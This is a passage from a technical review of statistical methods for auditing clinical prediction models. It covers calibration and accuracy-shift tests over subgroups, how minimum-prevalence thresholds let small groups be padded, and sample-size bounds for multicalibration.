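Feng and colleagues' proof of Type I error control requires that everyone who has the event in reality also has it in the simulation. This is guaranteed only if nobody's true rate exceeds p̂(x) + δ.

The null hypothesis ensures this for practically everyone when ε is zero, but when ε is 0.05 it allows up to 5% of people to have any true rate. In the example, members of the small group have a true event probability of 0.45, but the simulation uses 0.20. The real peak can then be higher than the simulated one, so the critical value no longer limits false rejections to 5%. Applying the size rule to both the real and the simulated outcomes doesn't help, because the error is in the simulated event rates.

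### When the search cannot pad

The search can only enlarge a group with people whose predicted residual is positive, because the cut-off is never below zero. An exact residual model would predict 0.30 for the small group and 0 for everyone else. Every cut-off would then select either the 4% or nobody, so the minimum would exclude the small group, as the auditor intended.

A residual model trained on a few thousand outcomes makes some errors. If its errors for the other 96% of people are as often positive as negative, about half of those people get a small positive prediction, and many cut-offs select enough people to meet the minimum. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the model still predicts 0.30 for the small group. A cut-off that selects just over 5% of the population then includes the small group and the 1% of people with the largest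 positive errors, whose average weight is about 0.05. Including these extra people reduces the expected score by less than 1%.

So a better residual model can make this alarm less likely. When ε is zero, noise in the residual model can only reduce the test's power. When ε is above zero, the noise also pads a small group past the minimum. Two auditors with the same data and the same ε could reach opposite conclusions because one's residual model predicts exactly zero for most people and the other's never does.

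Fewer people are available to pad a small group if the audited model over-predicts risk for most people. A reasonably accurate residual model will then predict mostly negative residuals, and might predict too few positive ones for the group to reach the minimum size.

### Two meanings of "no large miscalibrated group"

The example separates two hypotheses that are easy to confuse. For gaps in one direction, with g(x) = p₀(x) − p̂(x), they are:

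- the *pointwise null*: Pr(g(X) > δ) ≤ ε, so at most a share ε of people have a gap above the tolerance;
- the *subgroup-average null*: E[g(X) | X ∈ A] ≤ δ for every subgroup A with a prevalence of at least ε, so no large enough subgroup has an average gap above the tolerance.

Feng and colleagues state the pointwise null. Singh and colleagues use the subgroup-average null to test for lost accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues use it for average performance.

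If the subgroup-average null is true, then the pointwise null is true as well. To prove this, suppose the pointwise null is false, so that more than a share ε of people have a gap above δ. Together, these people form a subgroup that is large enough to count, and its average gap is above δ because every member's gap is. The subgroup-average null is therefore false too.

The reverse does not hold, and the 4% group is a counterexample. The pointwise null is true, but if we combine this group, which has a gap of 0.30, with another 2% that has no gap, the resulting subgroup has an average gap of 0.04 × 0.30 / 0.06 = 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05.

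When the model errs in both directions, the proof requires the auditor to average the absolute size of the gaps, so that opposite errors cannot cancel. Suppose the model under-predicts by 0.07 for 3% of people, over-predicts by 0.07 for another 3%, and is right for everyone else. Six per cent of people are outside the tolerance, so the two-sided pointwise null is false. But no subgroup of 5% or more has an average signed gap larger than 0.03 × 0.07 / 0.05 = 0.042 in either direction.

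Engineers and financial analysts make the same distinction. The probability of exceedance is the chance that a loss is above a threshold. The buffered probability, as *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) defines it, is the share of worst cases whose average loss equals the threshold. In the example, with the gap as the loss and 0.05 as the threshold, the probability of exceedance is 4%. The buffered probability is 24%, because the 4% group must grow to six times its size before its average gap falls to 0.05. The pointwise null compares the 4% with ε, while the subgroup-average null compares the 24% with ε. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), which applies the idea to the design of structures, notes that the buffered probability is more conservative.

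An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter, though it concerns accuracy and not calibration. They audited a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, and they set the target at 83%, with a minimum prevalence of 5%. Each of the 28 categories of fact made up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so none could qualify alone. The worst category had an accuracy of 58%. Padding it to 5% with cases at the overall rate of 88% gives an average of about 67%, well below the target. Under their null hypothesis this counts as a failure, and their automated auditor is designed to look for such groups. When it detects signs of a failure, it samples from the 5% of cases with the lowest predicted scores, however few of them are really bad.

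Statisticians searching for patients who benefit from a treatment face a similar choice. *Chiseling* (2025) limits the probability of reporting a subgroup whose average benefit is below a threshold, but the subgroup can still include people who do not benefit. *CAPITAL* (2021) selects patients so that their average benefit reaches a threshold. In an analysis of HIV drugs with a threshold of 0.35, adding a small penalty for negative effects reduced the selected subgroup to 73.4% of patients, and a large penalty reduced it to 35.6%. This suggests that many people in the larger subgroup had been included only because other members' benefits offset their own lack of benefit.

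### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to replace the pointwise null with the subgroup-average null. With all-or-nothing detectors, which give everyone in the candidate subgroup a weight of 1, the expected score is positive exactly when the subgroup's average gap is above δ. Rejecting the null because of the padded 4% group would then be correct.

Changing the wording alone is not enough. Suppose the small group has a gap of 0.30 and a prevalence of 0.5%, which is below the 0.8% boundary. The subgroup-average null is true, but a detector with weights of 0.30 and 0.01 still has a positive expected score, so the auditor must also give up the weights. The comparison with simulated outcomes still fails as well, because this null also allows some people to have gaps above δ. Singh and colleagues use all-or-nothing detectors and set the critical value by a different method, which controls Type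 I error only in the limit of large samples.

An auditor who adopts the subgroup-average null could also report more than the test result at one value of ε. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes finding the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst average performance is still acceptable. In the example, that size is 24%, the same as the buffered probability. Readers can compare this size with any minimum they think reasonable, but a few people with large gaps can produce the same size as many people with modest ones.

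Another option is to restrict the search to subgroups that a short rule can describe, which limits which patients can be added as padding. Suppose the 4% are patients over 80 with kidney disease. The search can't add an arbitrary 2% of other patients, but it could lower the age limit to 75. If the resulting subgroup contains 7% of patients, its average gap is still 0.17. If the only available rule is "has kidney disease", which covers 30% of patients, the average gap is 0.04 and the alarm doesn't go off. Whether a small group sets off the alarm therefore depends on which larger permitted groups contain it, so the auditor should include the permitted rules in the null hypothesis.

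An auditor who wants to know how many people are affected has to estimate that share, and the total score is a poor guide to it. A group of 10% with a gap of 0.15 has an expected score of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010, and the 4% group padded to 5% has one of 0.0095. The peaks are almost equally high, even though the pointwise null is false in the first case and true in the second.

To restore the guarantee, the auditor would have to allow for the worst case under the pointwise null, in which 5% of people are certain to have the event. With a prediction of 0.15 for everyone, those people contribute 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 to the expected score. A group with a gap of 0.30 would have to include more than 16% of the population to contribute more than that. The test would therefore miss most of the groups it was meant to find.

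To do better, the auditor needs assumptions about how the gap varies with people's features. If 45 of 100 similar patients have the event, each patient may have had a 45% risk, or those 45 may have been certain to have it and the rest certain not to. Outcomes alone can't distinguish these cases when no two patients have identical records. *Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023) assumes that the average response never falls as any feature increases, and selects a set of people who, with high probability, all have average responses above a chosen threshold. *Optimal subgroup selection* (2021) also looks for a region where everyone is above the threshold, searching among sets of limited complexity.

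An auditor could apply either method with the observed residual as the response and δ as the threshold. If the selected set clearly held more than a share ε of the population, that would be evidence against the pointwise null itself. Padding could not produce such a set, because people within the tolerance do not belong in it. The isotonic method's assumption is strong for residuals, however, because a model's gap may well rise with age up to 70 and then fall.

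## Testing whether accuracy fell in any large enough subgroup

Singh and colleagues built their method, SHIFT, on the subgroup-average null. SHIFT tests whether a classifier's accuracy, rather than its calibration, falls in some subgroup when the classifier moves from one setting, the *source*, to another, the *target*, for example from the hospital that trained it to a second hospital.

The search has the same form as in the calibration test by Feng and colleagues, because the auditor has to learn from the features who is affected. Here, the affected people are those whose error rate is higher in the target than in the source by more than τ, the tolerance for lost accuracy.

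But accuracy results are weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.30 for a group and classifies anyone below 0.50 as a non-event. If the group's true rate is 0.30 in the source and 0.10 in the target, the predictions are 0.20 too high in the target, but the error rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, so SHIFT would not flag the group. Accuracy can also fall while a model stays perfectly calibrated, if the target has more people with risks near 0.50, whose outcomes are hard to classify.

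### The hypothesis

Z₀(x) is the model's average loss among people with features x in the source, and Z₁(x) is the same average in the target. In all the experiments, a wrong classification has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, so Z₀ and Z₁ are error rates. A subgroup's error rate can rise because people with the same features now have different outcomes (*outcome shift*) or because the subgroup now contains more of the people whom the model already misclassified more often (*covariate shift*). SHIFT tests for each separately, and if it finds either, it runs further tests to find which variables explain it.

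The null hypothesis for outcome shift is

E₁[Z₁(X) − Z₀(X) | X ∈ A] ≤ τ for every subgroup A in 𝒜_ε,

where E₁ is an average over the target population and 𝒜_ε is the set of subgroups with a prevalence of at least ε in both the source and the target. Singh and colleagues rewrite it as

max over A in 𝒜_ε of E₁[(Z₁(X) − Z₀(X) − τ) h_A(X)] ≤ 0,

where h_A(x) is 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. The left-hand side is the maximum expected excess over the tolerance.

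The first version uses the conditional mean, which averages the excess over τ among subgroup members. The second uses an unconditional mean, which averages over the whole target population and counts non-members as zero, so it equals the conditional mean multiplied by the subgroup's prevalence. The two means have the same sign for any one subgroup, so the hypotheses are equivalent, but they can rank subgroups differently. Suppose τ is 0.05, and accuracy falls by 0.40 in a group containing 5% of people and by 0.15 in a group containing 40%. The conditional excess is 0.35 for the small group and 0.10 for the large one, but the unconditional excess is 0.0175 for the small group and 0.04 for the large one.

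A subgroup containing 0.1% of people can have a very large conditional mean, but its unconditional excess cannot exceed 0.001. If the conditional mean is positive, the excess is too, and a test with enough data can distinguish it from zero. Multiplying by prevalence therefore makes small subgroups harder to detect, but only ε excludes them from the hypothesis.

### A minimum in both populations

The reason the minimum applies to both populations is clearest in the test for covariate shift. This test compares a subgroup's average Z₀ in the target with its average in the source, and either average is noisy if the subgroup is rare in that population.

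The requirement excludes groups that are new to the target, where a model trained on the source might do badly. Suppose that patients with many emergency visits make up 1% of patients at the first hospital and 20% at the second, and that the model's accuracy for them falls by 0.30. With ε at 5%, this group doesn't count by itself, but it can count as part of a larger one. If the auditor adds another 4% of patients from each hospital, for whom accuracy hasn't changed, the combined group makes up 5% of the source and 24% of the target, and accuracy for it falls by an average of 0.25.

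That combined group meets the minimum, but the comparison is weaker than its size suggests. The group has 185 members in a source test set of 3,700 patients, and only 37 of them have many emergency visits. In the target, five-sixths of the group's members have many emergency visits, and the source error rate for such patients has to be estimated from those 37. The minimum applies only to the number of members in each population, so a subgroup can meet it even if its members differ between the two. SHIFT's theory for the covariate test separately requires that every kind of person in the target can also occur in the source, and Singh and colleagues suggest restricting the target to the people for whom this holds.

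Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, apply a minimum subgroup size only to the training data. They choose the subgroups there, then monitor the model's performance in each as new data arrive. A subgroup can therefore fall below the minimum later, and they rely on a t-test to allow for the noise. For example, a subgroup that held 5% of the training data might have only ten members among the latest 1,000 records. They would still monitor it, but its performance would have to drop a long way before the t-test flagged it.

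The covariate test can be misleading for large subgroups in another way. Suppose a model's error rate is 30% for patients with kidney disease and 10% for everyone else, regardless of age. In both hospitals 10% of patients have kidney disease, independently of age, but the share over 80 is 20% in the source and 5% in the target. The subgroup of patients who are over 80 *or* have kidney disease makes up 28% of the source and 14.5% of the target, so it easily meets a 5% minimum. Its error rate rises from 17% to 24%, only because the target has fewer patients over 80 without kidney disease to bring the average down. Singh and colleagues address this by using the training data to drop features unrelated to the loss before running the covariate test.

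### The argument from alarm fatigue

Singh and colleagues want the domain experts who set ε to choose τ as well. They suggest that in a safety-critical field such as healthcare, even a change of one or two percentage points might be meaningful. Fixing both numbers before the analysis stops an auditor from adjusting them until the test produces the result they want.

They use thresholds because of alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications on the subject and found no agreed definition. False alarms contribute to alarm fatigue by making staff distrust the system, but too many true alarms can also contribute to it.

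That last point is the best support for requiring a minimum prevalence. A hypothesis test already limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit true alarms that concern very few people, which become more common as datasets grow.

However, the studies that Michels and colleagues reviewed mostly concern nurses and other staff who work among patient monitors, and most measurements were questionnaires. A monitor can sound many times in a shift, whereas an auditor might run SHIFT once, when a hospital adopts a model, and get a handful of p-values. The argument is more convincing for a hospital that repeats the tests every week on dozens of models. But even then, alarm fatigue depends on how many alarms people receive and whether they can act on them, and a hospital may well be able to act on a problem that affects 2% of its patients.

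### Learning a subgroup and testing it

No auditor can check every subgroup in 𝒜_ε, so SHIFT uses sample splitting. On the training part of the source and target data, the auditor fits one model of the source error rate, Ẑ₀(x), and one of the target error rate, Ẑ₁(x). The candidate subgroup for outcome shift is then everyone for whom

Ẑ₁(x) − Ẑ₀(x) > τ.

Adding anyone with a predicted excess above zero raises the total, and adding anyone else lowers it, so this rule would find the maximum if the two models were exact and ε were zero. Unlike in the calibration test, the auditor doesn't try a range of cut-offs. No such simple rule exists for covariate shift, because a subgroup's average depends on its size in each population. The auditor searches a grid of two parameters and keeps the combination with the largest estimated excess.

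The auditor uses the remaining data to test whether the candidate's average excess is above zero. This is harder than the calibration test, in which the auditor compares outcomes with predictions that are known exactly, because the comparison here is with Ẑ₀, an estimate. If the fitted model gives a source error rate of 10% for the subgroup when the real rate is 13%, and the target error rate is 20%, accuracy appears to fall by 10 percentage points instead of 7. Collecting more test data from the target doesn't correct this error.

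SHIFT corrects for this with the source test data. The auditor measures how far the observed errors in that data depart from Ẑ₀, weights each person by how much more common similar people are in the target, and subtracts the result from the estimate. In the example, the correction is three points, which brings the estimate back to 7. The weights come from another fitted model, which may also be wrong, but the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each is off by a tenth, the product is a hundredth. The auditor then computes a p-value with a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the observations at random to measure how much the estimate varies by chance.

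In one simulation where only the mix of people had changed, the uncorrected test still indicated an outcome shift, while the corrected test kept its intended Type I error rate. The guarantee on that error rate holds only for large samples, and a subgroup near the minimum size may have few members even when the dataset is large.

### A minimum that the procedure leaves out

The minimum prevalence, ε, defines the hypothesis, but the procedure in the paper's appendix never uses it. The rule for outcome shift contains τ but not ε. The grid search for covariate shift uses the ratio between a subgroup's prevalence in the source and in the target, but not its size in either. The bootstrap doesn't involve ε, and the paper gives no instructions for handling a candidate that is too small. Unless the software adds a check that the paper doesn't describe, the user has to enforce the minimum.

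Singh and colleagues report detecting changes with as few as 500 observations, where a 5% subgroup has 25 members, but they recommend choosing ε so that the smallest subgroup has at least 100. At ε = 5%, that requires 2,000 observations. Splitting the data evenly leaves only 50 of those 100 members for testing. At an error rate of 20%, the standard error for 50 people is larger than the five-point tolerance used in several of their analyses.

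They also write that the null hypothesis is true if the affected subgroup's prevalence is below ε, but it can be false, because here too padding can bring a small group up to the minimum size. With ε and τ both at 0.05, the null hypothesis is false if accuracy falls by 0.30 for 4% of people and stays the same for everyone else, but true if it falls by 0.30 for only 0.5%.

An auditor whose candidate is too small therefore has to choose what to do with it:

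| What the auditor does | 4% affected (null false) | 0.5% affected (null true) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the small group anyway | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Discards it | Missed problem | Correctly no alarm |
| Enlarges it to 5%, then tests | Correct alarm | Correctly no alarm |

The table assumes accurate error-rate models and plenty of data. To enlarge the candidate subgroup, the auditor would rank people by their predicted loss of accuracy and lower the cut-off until the subgroup covers at least 5% of both populations. The auditor would have to do this on the training data, before looking at the test outcomes. Enlarging is the option that fits the hypothesis, because any rejection then concerns a subgroup that meets the minimum size.

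### Simulations in which the minimum could not matter

In the main comparison of power, Singh and colleagues audited a logistic regression with ten features. They changed the population only where the first feature was far from zero, a region with 7.8% of people, and set ε to 0.05 and τ to zero. They compared SHIFT with two kernel tests, KCI and MMD. KCI tests conditional independence, and MMD measures the distance between two samples. Both test for any difference between two distributions and have no minimum subgroup size.

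| Share of simulated datasets in which each test found the change | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Covariate shift | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The main text describes datasets of 8,000 observations per population, split in half, but the appendix says this comparison used 2,000 because the kernel tests were slow, and that SHIFT kept 80% of them for testing. That leaves about 31 members of the affected region in each training set and 125 in each test set. A power of 0.56 is more respectable at this sample size than it would be with 8,000 observations. The number of repetitions is also unclear. The paper gives it as 25, but a rate of 0.94 is impossible with 25 datasets, and the published confidence intervals are consistent with 50. For outcome shift, SHIFT's interval runs from 0.42 to 0.70 and KCI's from 0.16 to 0.40, so SHIFT's advantage is probably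 real, but its size is uncertain.

These results don't show how the minimum subgroup size, ε, affects the test, because the affected region was larger than ε and the minimum did not exclude it. For the outcome shift, ε could hardly have mattered anyway. Overall accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points in that simulation, which exceeds the tolerance of zero. The whole population counts as a subgroup, so the null hypothesis was false for any minimum.

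The simulations with 8,000 observations had positive tolerances, but the changes were widespread. In one, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9% because outcomes had changed. In the other, it fell from 90.9% to 85.5% because the mix of people had changed. SHIFT identified the right kind of shift in both. Singh and colleagues checked the Type I error rate on 50 datasets, where the intended rate of 5% corresponds to two or three rejections, so they could have detected only a large excess.

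### Two audits that found very large subgroups

In their first audit on real data, Singh and colleagues tested a neural network that predicts whether someone has public health insurance. They trained it on census data from Nebraska, where 19.9% of people had such insurance, and applied it to Louisiana, where 40.4% did. Average accuracy fell by 13.7%. With ε and τ both set to 0.05, SHIFT detected an outcome shift in a subgroup that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data and in which accuracy fell by 19.4%.

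In the second, they moved a model that predicts readmission of heart-failure patients from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%. They kept ε at 0.05 but lowered τ to 0.02. The covariate test picked out 41.8% of the patients at the second hospital, for whom accuracy fell by 15.4%. The number of emergency visits best explained the change, and the two hospitals had extracted this variable from their records in different ways. After correcting the extraction, they no longer found a significant loss with the covariate test.

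Both subgroups were more than eight times the minimum size. An auditor would have found the same ones with an ε of 1% or 20%, or with none, because the written procedure doesn't use ε to find or test a candidate. SHIFT selects everyone whose predicted loss of accuracy exceeds the tolerance, which is likely to be a large part of the population when the average loss is well above the tolerance. The audits show that SHIFT can find broad problems and help explain them, as it did with the emergency visits. But Singh and colleagues kept ε at 0.05 in all of these experiments, so we can't tell from them how many trivial alarms a minimum prevents or how many small failures it causes auditors to miss.

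A subgroup below the 5% minimum may have turned up when they tried to repair the insurance model. They retrained it for everyone, ran SHIFT again, and found a subgroup that the retraining had harmed, where the retrained model's AUC was 41.8. AUC measures how well a model ranks people with the event above people without it, and guessing gives 50. The confidence interval ran from 24.6 to 59.2, about five times as wide as the original model's interval in the subgroup from the first audit. The paper doesn't give the harmed subgroup's size, but an interval that wide suggests few people, perhaps fewer than 5% of the 2,440 used for the evaluation. If so, a strictly enforced minimum could have kept SHIFT from finding the harm. Updating the model only for the subgroup found in the first audit gave an AUC of 66.4 for the harmed group, though that interval was just as wide.

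## Multicalibration: a minimum size written into the definition

In research on *multicalibration*, ε largely determines how much data an auditor needs, whereas in SHIFT it is part of the hypothesis but plays no role in the calculations. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every subgroup in a stated collection. The subgroups may overlap, so the same patient can belong to the subgroups of women, people over 70, and women over 70 with diabetes.

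Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, proposed this as a safeguard against discrimination that arises during model training. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) gives a practical reason for it, citing a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that calibration errors in a system for managing high-risk patients differed by race. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone above a threshold on such a score, patients of different races can have different access to that care.

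Multicalibration requires the average prediction to match the event rate at every prediction value within each subgroup, which is stricter than requiring a match only across the whole subgroup. Suppose half of a subgroup gets a prediction of 0.10 and the other half gets 0.30, while the true rate is 0.20 in both halves. The subgroup's average prediction matches its event rate, but the predictor is not multicalibrated because it is off by 0.10 in both halves. The auditor therefore checks each *cell*, the part of a subgroup whose predictions fall in the same narrow range, such as women over 70 with predictions between 0.20 and 0.30.

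### Where size enters the original version

The definition in the 2017 preprint *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* sets no minimum prevalence for subgroups. A predictor is calibrated on a subgroup, with tolerance δ, if the auditor can set aside at most a share δ of the subgroup's members and find an average gap no larger than δ in every cell of the rest. In a hospital with 50,000 patients, the same condition applies to a subgroup of 20 as to a subgroup of 20,000.

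The algorithm that builds a multicalibrated predictor from data imposes the minimum size by requiring every subgroup in the collection to have a prevalence of at least ε. It starts by predicting 0.50 for everyone, then goes through the cells of each subgroup. If a cell's average prediction is too far from its estimated event rate, the algorithm shifts all the predictions in that cell to correct the difference. It repeats this until no cell needs correcting.

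The algorithm also skips any cell that holds less than a share δw of its subgroup, where w is the width of the prediction ranges. With a tolerance δ of 0.05 and ten ranges of width 0.1, it skips cells with less than 0.5% of the subgroup. Each subgroup has ten cells, so the skipped ones together hold less than 5% of its members. The definition lets the auditor set aside up to 5%.

The minimum prevalence guarantees that the corrections end. If a cell holds a share s of the population and its average gap is g, correcting it lowers the mean squared difference between predictions and true rates by s × g². That difference starts at 0.25 or less. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the smallest cell the algorithm corrects holds 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.025% of the population. If the estimates were exact, each correction would lower the difference by at least 0.000000625, so there could be at most 400,000 corrections.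 With ε at 1%, the limit is two million.

Each correction depends on the outcomes seen so far, and it changes which people fall into which cells. If the algorithm used the same data for every correction, it could end up fitting noise. Fresh data for each correction would avoid this at great expense. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues instead borrow a technique from differential privacy, which adds random noise to each estimate so that no estimate reveals too much about the particular sample. The cost then grows with the square root of the number of corrections. They prove that the algorithm needs a sample of the order of

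ln G / (δ^5.5 × ε^1.5),

where G is the number of subgroups. The estimates themselves account for one factor of 1/ε, because members of a small subgroup are rare in the sample. The remaining square root of 1/ε comes from the number of corrections. Lowering the minimum from 5% to 1% multiplies the sample by about 11.

### From people per cell to people overall

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, write the minimum into the definition. A cell counts only if its subgroup has a prevalence of at least ε and the cell holds at least a share ψ of that subgroup. A predictor is multicalibrated if the average gap in every cell that counts is at most δ in either direction. This resembles the subgroup-average null, but with a fixed list of cells instead of every possible subgroup. Individual gaps can still cancel within a cell.

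They ask how many people with known outcomes an auditor needs, rather than how to construct a predictor. The sample must be large enough that the measured gap is close to the true gap in every cell that counts, for every model under consideration. This closeness across those cells and models is called *uniform convergence*. If it holds with a margin of 0.05 and no measured gap is above 0.05, no true gap is above 0.10.

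Suppose an auditor checks one finished model on 100 subgroups, each split into ten prediction ranges, for a total of 1,000 cells. The auditor wants every measured gap to be within 0.05 of the true gap, and accepts a 5% chance that at least one is not.

The auditor first works out how many people each cell needs. A cell's measured gap can be wrong because its average outcome is off or because its average prediction is off. For a cell with k people and a margin of η, the probability that either average is off by more than η/2 is at most 4e^(−η²k/2), by a standard inequality. The auditor adds this bound up over 1,000 cells and requires the total to be at most 2.5%, half of the permitted chance of failure. This requires about 9,600 people per cell.

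A subgroup with prevalence ε contains about εn of the n people in the sample, and a cell with a share ψ of the subgroup contains about εψn. If ε is 5% and ψ is 10%, the cell contains about one in every 200 people in the sample.

Some cells will receive fewer people than expected, and the other half of the permitted chance of failure covers this. Shabat and colleagues make the sample large enough for the expected number in each cell to be four times the number needed. (Their proof would work with twice the number for any margin an auditor is likely to use.) The result is

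n ≥ 8 / (η² ε ψ) × ln(8GM / (qw)),

where

- η is the margin between the measured gap and the true gap
- ε is the minimum prevalence of a subgroup
- ψ is the minimum share of the subgroup that a cell must hold
- G is the number of subgroups and M the number of models under consideration
- w is the width of the prediction ranges
- q is the permitted chance of failure.

| | Minimum of 5% | Minimum of 1% |
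|---|---|---|
| Smallest cell that counts, as a share of the population | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| People needed in each cell | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| People needed overall | 7.7 million | 38.3 million |

If the minimum is one-fifth the size, the auditor must sample five times as many people to fill the cells, because the number needed in each cell doesn't depend on the minimum.

Few auditors have 7.7 million records with outcomes, and Feng and colleagues had at most 8,000 in their hospital audit. But the formula is very conservative because it has to hold for any population. At an event rate of 0.20, a normal approximation that allows for 1,000 cells gives about 1,050 people per cell. Filling the smallest cells on average would then take 210,000 people with a minimum of 5%, and still five times as many, 1.05 million, with a minimum of 1%.

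A better analysis cannot remove this factor. Shabat and colleagues consider a single model that gives a prediction of slightly more than one half to a share εψ of the population. Checking that prediction is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, and only the people who receive it provide information. The sample must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/(η²εψ).

Adding subgroups increases the required sample much less than lowering the minimum does, because G appears only inside the logarithm. If the auditor checked 2,592 subgroups, the number that Himmelreich and colleagues counted, the required sample would rise by 27%. Most of those subgroups would be far below a 5% minimum, however, so the guarantee would not cover them.

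Shabat and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on the original because it grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε^1.5. But the original bound is on the amount of data needed to build a multicalibrated predictor. Theirs is on the amount needed to check existing models, all of which may turn out to be badly calibrated, so it is the relevant bound for an auditor.

### Cells too thin to check

A subgroup can easily meet the minimum size and still have cells with very few people. Suppose a subgroup contains 5,000 of 100,000 patients, or 5%. If the model gives only 2% of the subgroup a risk above 0.70, that cell has 100 members. With ψ at 10%, the cell doesn't count, however wrong its predictions are.

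The excluded cells are often the ones with unusually high predictions, which may matter most to a hospital. In Feng and colleagues' mortality audit, for example, the problem was among high-risk patients under 60. Patients under 60 as a whole would probably meet any reasonable minimum prevalence, but the high-risk cell could be too small to be included.

Even a modest value of ψ can exclude most of a subgroup. With ten prediction ranges and ψ at 10%, nine cells could each hold 9.9% of the subgroup's members and the tenth could hold 10.9%. The audit would cover only the tenth cell, leaving out 89% of the subgroup. This is an extreme case, but predictions spread fairly evenly over their range would come close to it.

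Hebert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by tying the cut-off for thin cells to the number of cells. Under their rule, ψ would be 0.5% in this example, and the thin cells together could hold no more than 5% of the subgroup. Putting that value into the formula from Shabat and colleagues raises the sample size from 7.7 million to 153 million. An auditor could instead use fewer, wider prediction ranges, but opposite errors would then cancel more easily within a cell.

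Thin cells require even more data if the auditor wants a guarantee for an infinite family of models, such as every setting of a model's continuous parameters. Shabat and colleagues' bound for that case grows with 1/ψ². In their proof, they estimate a cell's event rate as a ratio with the cell's share of the subgroup in the denominator. When that share is small, a small error in it has a large effect on the estimated rate.

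### Weighting each cell by its size

Collina and colleagues set no minimum size in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). They multiply the size of each cell's average gap by the cell's share of the whole population, add up the results within each subgroup, and take the largest total over all subgroups. The predictor must keep this total below a target, r. Rare cells don't have to be excluded because this weighting makes their contribution small. A cell with 0.1% of the population and a gap of 0.40 adds 0.0004 to its subgroup's total, while a cell with 10% of the population and a gap of 0.02 adds 0.002.

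A sample that grows as 1/r³, apart from logarithmic factors, is provably enough to build a multicalibrated predictor with an error of at most r, and no method can do better when the number of subgroups may grow as r shrinks. Halving the target error thus takes about eight times as much data. For plain calibration, with no subgroups, the sample only has to grow as 1/r², because predicting the average event rate for everyone is enough.

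The extra factor of 1/r comes from a population designed to be hard to learn. People fall into m equally common types, where m is roughly 1/r. The true event rate rises from one type to the next in even steps, except that each type's rate is shifted up or down by about 1/m. The subgroups are chosen so that a multicalibrated predictor has to get nearly all of these rates right. Detecting a shift of 1/m in one type's rate takes about m² people of that type, and there are m types, so the auditor needs about m³ people.

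If the number of subgroups is fixed, the required sample grows only as 1/r². The subgroups then divide the population into a fixed number of pieces, and the predictor can use the average event rate in each piece. But ten overlapping subgroups can create up to 1,024 pieces, so this approach may not help much in practice.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to models that predict several linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. For k such quantities, with k at least two, the required sample size grows as 1/r^(k+2), or about 1/r⁵ for these three.

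These results describe how the sample grows but omit constants and some logarithmic factors, so an auditor can't calculate a sample size from them. Their upper bounds also rely on predictors that choose each prediction partly at random, so two patients with identical records may get different predicted risks. Collina and colleagues leave open whether a predictor without this randomness could do as well.

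Weighting by size also weakens the guarantee for small subgroups. In a subgroup with prevalence p, the average absolute gap across its cells can be as large as r/p. With r at 0.01, that is 0.02 for a subgroup containing half the population, 0.20 for a subgroup of 5%, and 1 for a subgroup of 1%. A gap cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee places no limit on errors in subgroups of 1% or less. For example, if 0.5% of patients have a true risk of 0.60 and the model predicts 0.10 for all of them, they contribute only 0.0025 to the error, a quarter of what the target allows.

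The target error is in effect a minimum prevalence. To compare the original bound with their own, Collina and colleagues note that a subgroup below the old minimum can't contribute more to the error than its prevalence. They therefore set both the minimum and the tolerance to roughly r, which turns the original bound into 1/r⁷.

An auditor who wants an average gap of at most δ in every subgroup of size at least ε can set r to ε × δ. With δ at 0.05, r would be 0.0025 for a minimum of 5% and 0.0005 for a minimum of 1%. The sample size grows as 1/r³, so lowering the minimum from 5% to 1% would make the sample 125 times as large.

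### Fixed collections and data-chosen subgroups

The auditor must choose the collection of subgroups before seeing the outcomes, but may then search within it as much as they like. The guarantee from Shabat and colleagues covers at once all the cells that count, so its margin of error still holds if the auditor reports only the cell with the largest measured gap.

The collection can be very large. With 50 yes-or-no features, an auditor can define 161,800 subgroups by the values of one, two or three features. Checking all of these instead of 100 subgroups raises the required sample size by 62%. The guarantee then holds for every subgroup in the collection, so it covers the one a search picks as the worst, even though the search used the data to pick it.

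The guarantee fails if the search can build subgroups from the outcomes without such a limit. If everyone in a sample of n people has different features, there are 2ⁿ possible subgroups, and the logarithm in the formula grows in proportion to n. The required sample is then always larger than the auditor's.

The residual models in Feng and colleagues' test fall between these cases. They produce subgroups that no auditor listed in advance, drawn from a set that is hard to count. Shabat and colleagues left the case of infinitely many subgroups of limited complexity to future work. Sample splitting avoids the need to count, because the test data are then used only on a short, fixed list of candidate subgroups.

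A successful check of a fixed collection is also stronger evidence than a search that finds nothing. If the sample is large enough and all the measured gaps are small, the auditor can state an upper limit on the true gap in every listed cell that counts. A hypothesis test that doesn't reject the model gives no such limit, because the residual models may have missed the affected people. But a search can find a subgroup that nobody thought to list, as Neher and Wolfson's did among heart-attack patients.

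## Worst-case performance over every subgroup of a given size

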